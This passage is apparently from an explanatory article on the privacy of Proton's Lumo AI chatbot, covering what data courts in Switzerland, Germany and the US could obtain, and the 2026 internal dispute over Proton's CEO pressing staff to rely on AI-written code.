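An order about a Lumo user today should produce a similar result. Proton could hand over the email address linked to the account and the last four digits of a payment card, but not readable copies of saved chats. This protects users much better than OpenAI could in the *New York Times* case. If Rakoff's reasoning about confidentiality depends on what a provider may collect and disclose, Lumo's terms might also help a defendant, although no court has tested that.

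A court might try to make Proton copy one user's new Lumo messages as they arrive. Lumo's model server handles every new message in readable form, and the French case shows that an authority can order Proton to start recording something it doesn't normally keep. In 2020, a German court ordered the encrypted email company Tutanota to build a way to copy unencrypted messages arriving in one suspect's mailbox, though Tutanota couldn't decrypt what it had already stored. There is no public evidence that Proton has received such an order for Lumo, and it is uncertain whether Swiss or German law would allow one.

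German law matters because Proton promises in Lumo's privacy policy to disclose data only if it receives a binding request from "the competent German authorities". The same policy puts the service under Swiss law and lists a Swiss company as its operator. The reference to Germany fits Proton's decision in 2025 to move its servers out of Switzerland, starting with Lumo. But even if its policy mentions only German authorities, a Swiss company can't ignore a Swiss order.

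Proton made that decision because of surveillance rules that the Swiss government had proposed in January 2025. The draft would have required many online services to identify their users, and larger ones to keep connection data for six months. It would also have required services to remove encryption they had applied themselves, though not end-to-end encryption between users. Yen said Proton would leave Switzerland rather than comply. The draft met broad opposition, and the government had not put it into force by the end of 2025.

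The exemption in those rules might not have covered the first five steps of Lumo's encryption, because Lumo's users send messages to a Proton server rather than to each other. Proton couldn't have removed the encryption on saved chats anyway, because it doesn't have the users' passwords.

Some data about Lumo's customers is also subject to American law. When it launched Lumo 2.0, Proton told businesses that their data would not be subject to American requests. Yet its privacy policy lists US companies, including Stripe, PayPal and Zendesk, that process payments or customer support in the United States. They don't receive chats, but an American court could ask Stripe who paid for a subscription. Customers can avoid that by paying in cash or Bitcoin.

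### The dispute over AI at Proton

Lumo's users also depend on the quality of Proton's software, which became a public issue on 29 October 2026, when the technology news site 404 Media published Cox's investigation into Yen's efforts to make staff use more AI. Cox spoke to eight current employees and one former employee, and saw internal messages, recordings and documents.

The central exchange took place in August in a chat channel for security staff. An employee asked for at least a few days to test new code by attacking it before customers received it, a routine check called penetration testing. Yen called this "bullshit and loser thinking" and insisted that Proton could be both fast and secure. He told the team to "stop lovingly handcrafting all our code and use AI more".

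Other evidence shows that the outburst was part of a wider push for AI at Proton. The company installed software on workers' computers to track how much AI-written code they produced, and Yen set up an email address for reporting anything that held up the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *Proton CEO Told Staff to Use AI More* (2026), a summary of the investigation, adds that Proton's chief technology officer, Bart Butler, told a meeting that AI had written 90% of the company's code in October. It also quotes an employee who wrote that security was "low in our prioritization at present".

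The pressure seems to have been partly financial. In an internal document that Cox quotes, Proton wrote that it was behind on its annual revenue target and called itself "an underperforming company". Proton tells Lumo's customers that it belongs to a nonprofit foundation whose sole mission is to advance privacy and freedom. That ownership may prevent a sale to an advertising company, but it evidently doesn't free Proton from commercial pressure.

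Proton had also planned to interview nearly all its staff again about how they use AI, implying that some could lose their jobs. Yen cancelled the interviews on 30 October, the day after the investigation appeared, as Cox (2026) reported in *Proton’s CEO Cancels AI ‘Re-Interviews’*. Many users had called for him to resign. Krištopaitytė (2026) reported in *Proton users cancel subscriptions over CEO’s AI push* that others were giving up their subscriptions, though it is unclear how many. Werdmuller (2026), in *Proton is AI-pilled and calls caution "loser thinking"*, advised journalists to think twice before using Proton.

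On 1 November, Proton published Butler's memo on AI, often called the company's manifesto. Butler had written it for staff, and 404 Media had already seen it, though its publication looked like a reply to the criticism. He argues that Proton's mission is at risk if it falls behind on AI, and that engineers should now help language models write better code faster instead of writing it themselves. He wants them to lead teams of AI agents and step in when the agents get stuck. According to Netzwoche's *Proton gerät mit aggressivem KI-Kurs in die Kritik* (2026), Butler also wrote that people are, he hopes, much less likely than language models to hallucinate or be misled by malicious input. That is a good argument for careful human review. Netzwoche reported that by 10 November Yen had apologised for some of his remarks.

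The evidence for what executives said and ordered is strong, because it includes written messages and recordings. A Proton spokesperson didn't dispute the reporting and admitted that the company had sometimes been "too blunt or too slow in explaining ourselves". The allegation that a culture of fear keeps staff from raising security concerns comes from nine people in a company of several hundred, and unhappy employees are more likely to speak to a reporter. But if the allegation is true, many others would be afraid to talk.

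There is also no proof that the policy has made Proton's products less secure. The employee's remark about priorities is a serious warning from someone in a position to know, but another employee told 404 Media that engineers still try to build securely. AI-written code isn't necessarily worse than code written by people, and AI can help find mistakes in both. Customers have more reason to worry that the chief executive ridiculed a request for a few days of testing.

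Lumo's privacy depends on Proton's software working as described. A mistake in the app could send a key to the wrong place, and a debugging tool left running on the model server could record messages despite the no-logs policy. Outsiders have a reasonable chance of finding the mistake in the app because its code is public, but they would probably not find the debugging tool on the server. AI Paper Trail users face a similar problem because they rely on Proton to delete the chat histories they upload.

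Cox's account also raises doubts about how openly Proton discusses its products' limits. In May 2026, Proton introduced encryption designed to resist future quantum computers, but at first it protected only new emails. Cox reported that Yen was unhappy that the company was drawing attention to this limitation. Lumo's sales pages also do not mention the moment when Proton's server can read a message.

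The dispute matters to people who accept Proton's warning and are deciding whether to move their private conversations to Lumo. It doesn't affect the accuracy of Proton's survey, because the testing habits of Proton's engineers had no influence on what 4,014 people told a pollster. Meta also uses chats for advertising whether or not Lumo has a serious flaw.
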